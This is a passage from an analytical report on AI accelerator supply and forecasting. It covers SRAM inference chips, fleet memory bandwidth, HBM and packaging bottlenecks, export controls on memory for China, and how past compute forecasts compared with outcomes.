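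For the largest models, Nvidia projects up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt from the two racks together. The baseline is the GB200 rack at 400 tokens per second per user, according to daily.dev. In tests by Ibarra and colleagues, Blackwell couldn't serve even the smaller DeepSeek R1 at 350, so the old rack barely works at the baseline speed, if at all. Part of the gain also comes from Rubin. The only independent LPX measurement so far is for Gemma, a model about one-thirtieth the size of those in the projection.

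### Who saw it coming

Cerebras launched its 40 GB wafer in 2021, so someone who followed only the specifications would have seen almost nothing change before the contracts of December 2025. But speed had become more valuable. A person reading a chatbot's answer gains little from speeds above 100 tokens per second, whereas agents and reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can produce thousands of tokens before anyone sees a result. Generating 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 1.5 seconds at LPX's measured speed.

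Customers were willing to pay more for faster output. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was supposed to run 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Xie and colleagues work, spent 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026.

Specialists were late to notice the value of SRAM machines. Xie and colleagues admit that their firm had long dismissed them and changed its mind only after Nvidia's deal with Groq. Cerebras and Groq chose SRAM before large language models existed, so they can't have been planning for agents. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, did assume specialised inference chips. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so an attentive forecaster had about fifteen months before the Groq deal to connect longer outputs with a chip that was already available.

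The demand may not last in its current form. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that speed matters mainly while a person is waiting, and that agents working overnight will need large, cheap memory instead. Nvidia expects agents to need speed too, and is targeting up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents that communicate with one another, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). The price customers pay for faster service is probably the best early sign of which view is right, because it is public and changes much sooner than the hardware.

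## Why the installed fleet changes more smoothly than the newest chip

SRAM machines have barely changed the world's total computing capacity because so few are in use. Each new GPU model also starts out as a small share of the total, because it joins millions of older chips and the supply of memory and packaging limits how many Nvidia can build. To predict how much AI the world can train or run, a forecaster has to follow the installed fleet, meaning all the accelerators in use at a given time.

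### Counting the world's memory bandwidth

The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, and Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI uses the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, because memory bandwidth often limits decoding.

For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's bandwidth and adds up the results. Most companies don't publish their shipments, so it estimates Nvidia's by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price.

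The published 90% interval is 68 to 75 million TB/s, with growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. It is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty about which variant of each chip sold best. Errors in the number of chips can be larger. The revenue model in Epoch AI's sales data gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million outside China. At 8 TB/s each, the additional 460,000 chips would add 3.7 million TB/s, about half the width of the interval.

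The total also differs from the fleet in use because it includes chips not yet installed in a data centre and doesn't subtract retired ones. Because the count starts from zero in 2022, its growth rate overstates the real fleet's in the first year or two.

Total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is slower than the growth in memory bandwidth. The H200 explains some of that gap because it added bandwidth but no computing power. But computing power and bandwidth rose by almost the same factor from the H100 to the B200, so part of the gap probably arises because the two data series cover different things.

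### Launches in the shipment data

A 4.1-fold yearly rate is an average, so it could hide a sudden jump. A jump would be easier to see in Epoch AI's figures for the computing capacity sold each quarter. The one obvious change of pace in those figures is a slowdown. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The 2023 surge coincided with the H100, but the chip accounts for only a small part of it. The H100's peak rate was about 3.2 times that of its predecessor, the A100. Epoch AI estimates prices of roughly $12,000 for an A100 and $31,000 for an H100, so a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic. The rest of the sixfold growth must have come mostly from higher spending. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion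 in the next. To anticipate the surge, a forecaster in 2022 would have needed to predict ChatGPT's effect on budgets far more than the H100's performance.

Blackwell quickly took over Nvidia's sales, bringing in about a third of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next. But there was no second surge like the one in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed recently, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales before August 2026, and the chip brought in about 17% of the company's revenue in its first quarter of sales.

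A single company's shipments can jump. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second (the unit measures each chip's arithmetic rate relative to an H100's). Broadcom shipped 65% more chips, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it was about 30 million by the end of September, so the extra million from Broadcom was about 3% of the fleet.

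The unit used to measure computing capacity affects the growth estimate more than any one of these launches does. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Counting only H100-equivalents would have underestimated the growth by a factor of 1.8. But a single year's comparison can't establish whether the growth came in a step.

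### How a mixed fleet absorbs a jump

The H200 had 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and buyers switched to it over about a year. Epoch AI inferred the H200's share of Hopper shipments from press reports, and that share is enough to calculate the average bandwidth of a newly shipped Hopper GPU.

| Quarter | H200's share of Hopper shipments | Average bandwidth (TB/s) | Rise in one quarter |
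| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2024 | 5% | 3.42 | – |
| Q3 2024 | 25% | 3.71 | 8% |
| Q4 2024 | 55% | 4.15 | 12% |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 4.58 | 10% |

The total bandwidth of all AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 42% a quarter, so a 12% rise in part of one quarter's shipments is almost impossible to see. Some of this smoothness is assumed, however, because Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the shares, and such a curve can't contain a sudden step.

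A made-up fleet makes the effect easier to follow. Suppose the world has 100 chips with one unit of bandwidth each, and the number of chips doubles in a year. Of the 100 new chips, 70 are the old type and 30 are a new type with 2.4 times the bandwidth. The total is

100 + 70 + 30 × 2.4 = 242

Without the new chip, the fleet's bandwidth would have been 200. A 140% improvement in the chip has raised the fleet's bandwidth by 21%, which is about three months of growth for a fleet that doubles every year. In general, the fleet's gain is the new chip's share of the fleet times its improvement, here 15% times 140%.

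If the number of chips keeps doubling and every later purchase is the new type, the rest of the gain arrives over the following years.

| Year | Chips | New type | Total bandwidth | Relative to a fleet without the new type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 242 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 400 | 230 | 722 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 800 | 630 | 1,682 | 2.10 |

The fleet eventually gets nearly the whole improvement. By then another generation is usually on sale, and the regular arrival of new generations makes up much of the trend.

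Real fleets can turn over faster than the one in the example. By October 2025, about a year after Blackwell's first shipments, Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells and 4 million Hoppers outside China. If about 1.3 million of the Hoppers were H200s, the 7 million GPUs averaged 5.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That was 1.5 times the Hopper average, while a new Blackwell had 2.1 times the Hopper average. Rapid growth keeps the fleet young, so the smoothing is weaker than it would be in a mature industry.

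The example also assumes that buyers get as many new chips as they would have bought of the old type, which a fixed budget wouldn't allow. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB200 but costs 1.94 times as much per hour, so the money for 30 old chips would buy only about 15 new ones. The total would then rise by less than 4%, to 207 instead of 242.

### Production is the smallest of three numbers

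Even an unlimited budget wouldn't help if the parts weren't available. An accelerator needs logic dies, CoWoS packaging and HBM, so the number that manufacturers can build is

chips = min(logic wafers × chips per wafer, packaging wafers × packages per wafer, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

after allowing for defects at each stage. Suppose there is enough logic for 300 chips, enough packaging for 100 and enough HBM for 80. The industry can build 80. Doubling the packaging capacity wouldn't add a single chip. With 25% more HBM it could build 100, at which point packaging would become the limit.

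Packaging was the first of the three to run short. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 over the year, and the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86%.

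HBM then became the main limit. The same four companies bought 64% to 68% of the world's HBM during 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. These percentages are weaker evidence of a shortage than those for packaging, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what memory makers sold. A high share means that other companies bought little HBM, which could happen even if factories stood half empty. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

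Epoch AI has published two slightly different sets of shares for 2025. The first comes from its earlier analysis of the three inputs.

| Input | Share in the first estimate | Supply in the first estimate | Share in the later estimate | Supply in the later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | over 90% | $31.6 billion | 90% | $35 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 580,000–625,000 wafers | 87% | about 645,000 wafers |
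| Advanced logic | 12% | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | 10% | 3.8 million wafers |

The amounts consumed hardly changed between the two estimates, with logic going from about 400,000 wafers in the first to 380,000 in the second. The first estimate compared chips sold in 2025 with parts made weeks or months earlier, when the growing industry was producing less, so similar consumption was a larger share of supply. Both estimates support the same conclusion about which inputs were scarce.

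Logic manufacturing was a less strict limit because phone and PC chips are made in the same factories, and AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects this limit to tighten over the next few years as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. AI chips will then need a larger share of the most advanced wafers, and outbidding other buyers will become harder.

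The same analysis, from May 2026, expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. In October, SK Hynix warned that the general memory shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company profits when customers believe this, but they have also acted on it by signing long-term agreements that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026) reported that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in a quarter, largely because of memory. Weaker demand could still end the shortage early. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

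HBM is also the largest component cost in making a chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in all the cost estimates pushed it in the same direction. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, and logic stayed near 13%. At a 63% share, a 35% rise in HBM prices raises an accelerator's total component cost by about 22%.

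### Scarce memory changes the chips

When HBM supply limits chip production, a better package raises the bandwidth of each chip more than it raises the bandwidth added to the fleet. Forty stacks of HBM are enough for eight H100s, with a total of 27 TB/s, or five B200s, with a total of 40 TB/s. The same number of stacks therefore adds 1.5 times as much bandwidth to the fleet, although each B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100. All of the fleet's gain comes from faster stacks, because putting eight stacks in a package instead of five only concentrates the same memory in fewer chips.

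The number of layers in each memory stack matters too. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200, but its stacks have twelve layers of DRAM instead of eight, so each package uses 96 memory dies instead of 64. Nvidia's move to the B300 in the second half of 2025 therefore increased the memory used per unit of bandwidth by 50%, just as HBM was becoming scarce.

Going back to shorter stacks reverses this. Twenty-four DRAM dies make two 12-high stacks or three 8-high ones. A stack's bandwidth doesn't depend on its height, so the three shorter stacks provide 1.5 times the total bandwidth. Each shorter stack also has fewer bonds that can fail. If 99% of bonds succeed, as in the earlier yield example, the factor rises to 1.56.

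Nvidia seems to be doing this already. In August 2026, it reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make more of Rubin's HBM4 in 8-high stacks, with heat and packaging yields among the reasons (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). It has considered the same change for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) describes the number of layers as a trade-off between memory per GPU and the number of GPUs a company can ship, although TrendForce thinks Nvidia cares more about faster connections than about volume for Rubin Ultra. Several cloud companies are also considering less HBM for their own chips.

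A forecaster who tracks memory per chip would record these changes as a step backwards, even though they can make the fleet larger. How much larger depends on the supply of logic and packaging, because using all the extra stacks in packages of the same design takes 1.5 times as much of both. At the end of 2025, the four designers were using 84% of CoWoS capacity, so even with all of the remaining 16%, they could have built at most 19% more chips.

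HBM supply should continue to grow, but more slowly than the fleet has been growing. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to rise 50% to 60% in 2027. New computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep up that pace with 55% more HBM, each gigabyte would have to support about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before. Shorter stacks could provide most of that increase once, but not every year.

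Memory makers could shift more of their factory capacity to HBM, but the same capacity produces fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, and in August 2026 TrendForce relayed a report that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. AI companies may therefore have to pay considerably more for HBM before any memory maker converts a production line.

### Export controls on memory for China

In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China, suddenly cutting the country's access to a necessary part. Forecasters could not have predicted this policy change from trends in chip technology, although Chinese buyers clearly anticipated it.

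SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December. Epoch AI assumes these were mostly older 16-gigabyte stacks, which would make them worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four such stacks, so the shipments would be enough for about 1.75 million accelerators.

The stockpiling also appears in Epoch AI's component data, as purchases by companies other than the four American designers. These purchases fell from about 36% of the world's HBM ($2.65 billion) in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% ($940 million) in the next quarter. The figures are what remains after subtracting the four designers' purchases, so they also include errors in the model, and Epoch AI considers its quarterly figures less reliable than its annual ones. But a change this large, in the same months as the reported stockpiling, is unlikely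 to be noise.

Worldwide, the controls mostly moved memory from one group of buyers to another. Nvidia's share of HBM spending rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, partly because Chinese companies could no longer compete for it. China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, counting the chips it makes itself, so even a severe shortage there would be hard to see in a global total.

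In China, the stockpile delayed the effect. By October 2026, Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise their output, two people told Reuters (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Companies were buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. A forecaster who knew about the controls in December 2024 could have predicted a shortage, but would have needed an estimate of the stockpile to predict when the shortage would start to affect chipmakers.

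Huawei's output is uncertain because the company doesn't publish it, and Epoch AI relies on estimates by outside analysts. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, while no Chinese manufacturer yet made HBM in volume. Outsiders can't easily tell how long that supply will last. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the company's largest known sites, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

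Domestic production could eventually undo the break. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began making small quantities of HBM3E by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, and in October it expected to start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the older HBM3. If CXMT raised its yield from 25%, the middle of that range, to SK Hynix's level, the same production line would supply about 2.8 times as much HBM. Reports of CXMT's yield are therefore probably the best early sign of a recovery in Chinese output.

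## How earlier hardware forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters can now check several dated predictions about the installed fleet and the chips in it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, makes the most detailed ones, projecting chip production, computing power and memory up to the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, estimated how many chips manufacturers could supply by the end of the decade. A 2008 study for DARPA, the American military's research agency, worked out what a supercomputer would need to reach one exaFLOP/s (a million TFLOP/s). The table scores these predictions, along with company roadmaps and simple extrapolations.

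| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA study, 2008 | Engineering model | 67 megawatts for one exaFLOP/s with 2015 technology | First such machine in 2022, at 21 megawatts | The 2015 goal was seven years early, as the study feared |
| Nvidia, March 2014 | Vendor roadmap | GPU with stacked memory in 2016 | P100 in April 2016 | None |
| O'Connor, June 2014 | Memory specifications | 0.5–1 TB/s from four HBM stacks | 0.72 TB/s in the P100 | None |
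| Epoch AI's memory trend, 2023 | Extrapolation | 6.7 TB/s for a 2026 flagship | 19.2 TB/s | 65% too low |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Supply-chain model | Packaging and HBM limit chip output | Both did in 2025 | None so far |
| Nvidia, March 2025 | Vendor roadmap | Rubin in late 2026 with 288 GB and 13 TB/s | On time, with 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s | Bandwidth 32% too low |
| HBM4 standard, April 2025 | 84% of the standard's maximum | 13.8 TB/s for Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 28% too low |
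| Nvidia's fleet growth since 2019 | Extrapolation | 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | About 20 million sold | 20% too low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Supply-chain model | 18 million by the end of 2025 | About 20 million sold, 16 million running | 10% too low or 12% too high |
| Dean, April 2025 | Supply-chain model | 40 million by the end of 2026 | Probably 46–53 million sold | 13–25% too low |
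| Dean, April 2025 | Extrapolation and rumours | One Rubin equals six H100s | Four with 16-bit numbers, nearly nine with 8-bit | Size, in both directions |
| Dean, April 2025 | Product roadmap | 19.2 TB/s and 768 GB in 2027 | 19.2 TB/s and 288 GB in 2026 | Bandwidth a year late, capacity 2.7 times too high |

### The number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Dean forecast 18 million "available", which could mean either chips sold or chips running. Most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total is more certain than that, but the 10%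 gap between Dean's forecast and estimated sales still doesn't mean much.

The two sources define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit operations only. The results agree for most chips. Dean also leaves out chips much weaker than an H100, such as Google's TPU v5e, but these add only about half a million to Epoch AI's total.

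The 2025 forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected that number to grow 2.1-fold in a year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that there were about 7 million and that the total then tripled. If Dean had started from 7 million and assumed the same growth rate, he would have predicted about 15 million, a quarter too low.

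Most of the excess in the starting point came from before 2024. Dean put the total at 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's listed sales for 2022 and 2023 total 1.6 million. Those sales exclude older chips and, before 2024, chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Dean had checked the starting point against Epoch AI's 2024 report, which estimated that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and that Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000. The midpoints for those four companies alone add up to about 2.6 million.

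Dean multiplies two yearly growth factors to get a growth rate of about 2.2 times a year. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much computation per unit of silicon area, which was Epoch AI's historical trend, and manufacturers would make 1.65 times as much silicon into finished chips.

Dean based the 1.65 on company plans, recent growth and the difficulty of making newer hardware. TSMC had announced that its packaging capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. But packaging and HBM capacity had both reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean expected manufacturers to beat their plans and double output. Dean then divided this factor of two by 1.2, because taller memory stacks and newer packaging are harder to make.

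TSMC's packaging capacity did grow by a factor of 1.7 over 2025. Chip output grew faster, to about 13 million H100-equivalents for the year instead of the forecast 11 million. If the average chip was as efficient as Dean expected, manufacturers used 1.9 times as much silicon in 2025 as Dean estimated for 2024.

This is likely because output depends on capacity throughout the year, while the factor of 1.7 compares the start of 2025 with its end. If capacity rose steadily by a factor of 2.5 during 2024 and by a factor of 1.7 during 2025, its average for 2025 would be 1.9 times its average for 2024, enough to explain the faster growth in silicon.

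Dean's forecast of 40 million for 2026 looks too low for chips sold and about right for chips running. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to each quarter of 2025 gives a total of 53 million sold by the end of 2026, and applying it only to the last quarter of 2025 gives 46 million. If chips start running a quarter after they are sold, 37 to 44 million would be running by then. These totals are well above the 30 million for September 2026 implied by Epoch AI's first count of "more than 15 million", because that count left out most of the last quarter of 2025.

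Dean also correctly identified packaging and HBM as the limits on supply. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2023, so Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to hold back production before 2028. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks in 2025, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023.

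The forecast for a single leading company was even closer. Dean forecast that such a company would have 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million, for the period from July 2025 to February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, based on the electrical capacity of its data centres.

### The performance of one chip

Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, six times the H100's rate. A larger area of silicon would contribute a factor of 2.4, and more computation per square millimetre would contribute a factor of 2.5, or about 1.35 per year over three years.

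NVIDIA lists Rubin's dense performance as 4 PFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 PFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. The H100's 8-bit rate is 1.979 PFLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rubin is equal to four H100s in 16-bit work and 8.8 in 8-bit work, so the forecast of six was too high for 16-bit work and too low for 8-bit work.

The area forecast was also too high. Rubin has two full-sized dies, so it has about twice the H100's silicon, not 2.4 times. Efficiency per unit of area rose by a factor of about 2.0 for 16-bit numbers and 4.4 for 8-bit numbers, or 1.26 and 1.64 a year over the same three years. The historical rate of 1.35 a year was too high for 16-bit numbers and too low for 8-bit numbers.

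Dean could have avoided the error in area. Blackwell already had two dies close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so a two-die package could grow by only about 5%. Nvidia had also shown Rubin with two dies in March 2025, a month before the forecast came out. Dean later acknowledged not updating the forecast after that announcement.

Dean's memory projections were less accurate than they look. The table lists a "Rubin Ultra" for 2027 with 12 stacks of HBM4 and a total bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, which is exactly what the ordinary Rubin delivers in 2026. But Dean assumed 1.6 TB/s per stack, while Rubin has only eight stacks at 2.4 TB/s each. The capacity projection was much further off, at 64 GB per stack compared with an actual 36 GB.

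The ratio of memory capacity to bandwidth matters when using such a table to estimate how many AI models a chip can run. Dean's forecast chip would take 40 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, while Rubin takes 15. If each full read produces one token per user, Dean's chip could give each user 25 tokens per second and Rubin could give each user 67. Rubin is faster for each user but has room for far fewer conversations.

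Dean's table also includes an improved Cerebras wafer for 2027, with 72 GB of on-chip memory, up from 44 GB. That date hasn't arrived, but the 64% increase looks doubtful now that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

Power use is harder to score because estimates for Rubin differ. Dean allowed about 3,300 watts of data-centre power for each Rubin. NVIDIA says that 40,000 Rubins fit in a 100-megawatt data centre in its recommended configuration, or 2,500 watts each. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, would give 4,600 watts each at Rubin's highest power setting.

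### Whether the capacity was useful

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and judged compute growth "mostly on pace". Averaged across all the quantitative categories, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about compute, so the researchers averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75%.

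The researchers were grading their own forecasts and so had an interest in the outcome, but Epoch AI's sales figures support their verdict on compute. They also reported that one forecast may have failed. Dean had expected a leading company to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations between July 2025 and February 2026. The researchers' best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies rarely publish such figures.

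If that guess is right, the chips arrived roughly on schedule and the companies used them for something else. A hardware forecast can't show how developers will divide their chips among one huge training run, many smaller ones and serving customers. Dean called that part of the forecast "exploratory and uncertain".

The choice of unit caused a larger error than the chip count. Dean called arithmetic performance "a strong proxy" for the capacity to both train and run models. A forecaster who predicted arithmetic performance perfectly and used it to estimate the capacity to run AI agents would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year, according to Epoch AI's newer index of inference performance.

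Dean partly avoided this problem by using memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance in the forecast for the scenario's AI research assistants. But the headline totals of 18, 40 and 100 million are based only on arithmetic performance.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated how large a training run could become by 2030 if electricity, chips, data or communication delays set the limit. Its central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. These figures allow for the chips that other companies would need and those used to serve customers.

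Even the low end of the range equals the number of chips the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. The range is wide mostly because growth compounds. After six years, an industry that doubles its output every year produces 13 times as much as one that started at the same size and grew 30% a year. A range this wide will be hard to prove wrong, but a narrower one would have required confidence about factories that nobody had yet decided to build.

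The report's account of the supply chain has held up so far. It identified packaging and HBM as the main constraints on chip production more than a year before Epoch AI's data showed AI companies buying nearly all of both. For forecasting 2025, this was more useful than the 2030 total because it showed which suppliers' expansion plans to watch.

### The exascale study

The DARPA study's forecast can be tested over a much longer period. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist, led a group that asked whether a machine could reach one exaFLOP/s by 2015 using about 20 megawatts. The group concluded that no combination of mature technologies could do it. Its most aggressive design, using circuits it expected to be available by 2015, needed about 67 megawatts.

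The pessimism about reaching one exaFLOP/s by 2015 was justified. The fastest supercomputer that year, China's Tianhe-2, reached only about 3% of an exaFLOP/s and drew 18 megawatts. Frontier was the first to pass one exaFLOP/s on the standard Linpack test, in May 2022, seven years after the target date. It reached 1.1 exaFLOP/s at 21 megawatts, very close to the power target.

Kogge's group also expected memory to be scarce. Its design had about 3.6 petabytes of DRAM for one exaFLOP/s of peak arithmetic. Frontier's 37,632 GPUs have 128 GB of HBM each, a total of 4.8 petabytes for a peak of about 1.7 exaFLOP/s, or 2.8 petabytes per exaFLOP/s. Including the DRAM attached to Frontier's CPUs roughly doubles that ratio. The group's forecast was close for one made fourteen years earlier.

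The study discussed 3D stacking as a way to shorten the path between memory and processor. Frontier uses stacked memory, but the stacks sit beside the processor dies. HBM didn't exist in 2008, so the group could identify the need for something like it but couldn't know its form. The design also used about 220,000 processor chips, six times the number of GPUs in Frontier. Much of that difference comes from seven more years of transistor improvements, so it isn't really an error in a design meant for 2015.

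### Comparing the methods

Dean's supply-chain model predicted growth no better than a simple extrapolation. When the Hopper generation still made up 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculated that this total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Applying that rate to 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 gives 16 million a year later. Dean's growth rate gives 15 million from the same starting point. The actual total was 20 million.

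Extrapolation works only if the forecaster picks a sensible period. In 2023, quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Someone who projected that rate from the 1.3 million H100-equivalents sold that year would have expected 46 million in 2025, about 3.5 times too many. The growth rate for the largest machines also changed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered more than 500 systems, and the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's summary. Epoch AI also reports that the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The two datasets measure slightly different things, but a forecaster using the older rate would have underestimated capacity within a year.

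When a forecast is wrong, a supply-chain model lets forecasters see which part failed, while a straight line through past totals does not. In Dean's forecast, the growth rate for packaging was nearly right, but the estimate of existing chips was too high and the conversion from capacity to yearly output was too low.

Foundry roadmaps were among the best inputs to forecasts. TSMC's planned growth of 1.6-fold a year was close to the 1.7-fold growth it achieved in 2025. A foundry has to order equipment and prepare buildings long before it packages a chip, so its plan for the next year or two mostly reflects spending it has already committed to. But the plan doesn't cover how much computation each package will do, and TSMC's earlier 2.5-fold expansion shows that a foundry can change its plans quickly when customers are willing to pay.

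Nvidia's roadmaps have predicted dates and package layouts well, but memory speed poorly. Their accuracy also owes something to Nvidia's experience, and newcomers' schedules slip more. Sandisk's stacked flash is already behind its first schedule, and Intel delivered the last processors for the Aurora supercomputer about two years after the machine was due. Memory standards gave a good estimate of memory speed for the H100 but a poor one for Rubin, because by then Nvidia was asking suppliers to exceed the standards.

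Forecasting surveys offer only indirect evidence about hardware. According to AI Futures Project, respondents to the AI 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The revenue error matters more here because chip orders depend on what AI companies can afford. Dean also forecast too low, predicting $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year.

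### Which errors were avoidable

Few of the errors in dates were large, and at least one was avoidable. Dean correctly forecast that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026, but listed 2027 as the year of peak use for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia had said Rubin Ultra would not arrive until the second half of 2027, and Blackwell took about half a year after its first shipments to make up most of Nvidia's sales.

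Only some of the errors in size were avoidable. A forecaster in April 2025 could have checked Rubin's silicon area and number of memory stacks against Nvidia's preview, and given separate figures for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. But nobody outside Nvidia could have known that it would later demand much faster memory to match AMD.

The errors in volume were harder to avoid. Epoch AI's detailed sales data didn't appear until January 2026, so Dean had to combine scattered reports about a few large buyers. Dean could easily have used average capacity over each year, which would have brought the forecast growth rate closer to the actual rate. But a forecaster would still have had to guess how much more companies would spend, and most people guessed too low.

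The error in usefulness was large and easy to reduce. It was well known in 2025 that arithmetic limits some work and memory limits other work, and the memory bandwidth of each major chip was public. Dean already had the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of the main Nvidia products, and could have multiplied the bandwidth figures by the same sales estimates to get a second total. A forecaster could then have seen that the fleet's memory bandwidth was growing at a different rate from its arithmetic capacity, but would still have missed gains from faster networks between chips.

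## How models of AI takeoff can represent hardware jumps

Models of AI takeoff predict takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI passes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Most of them describe hardware with a single compute figure, a weakness they share with Dean's headline forecast. A modeller using such a figure has to either ignore faster memory or treat it as an improvement in everything a chip does.

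### Hardware in the main models

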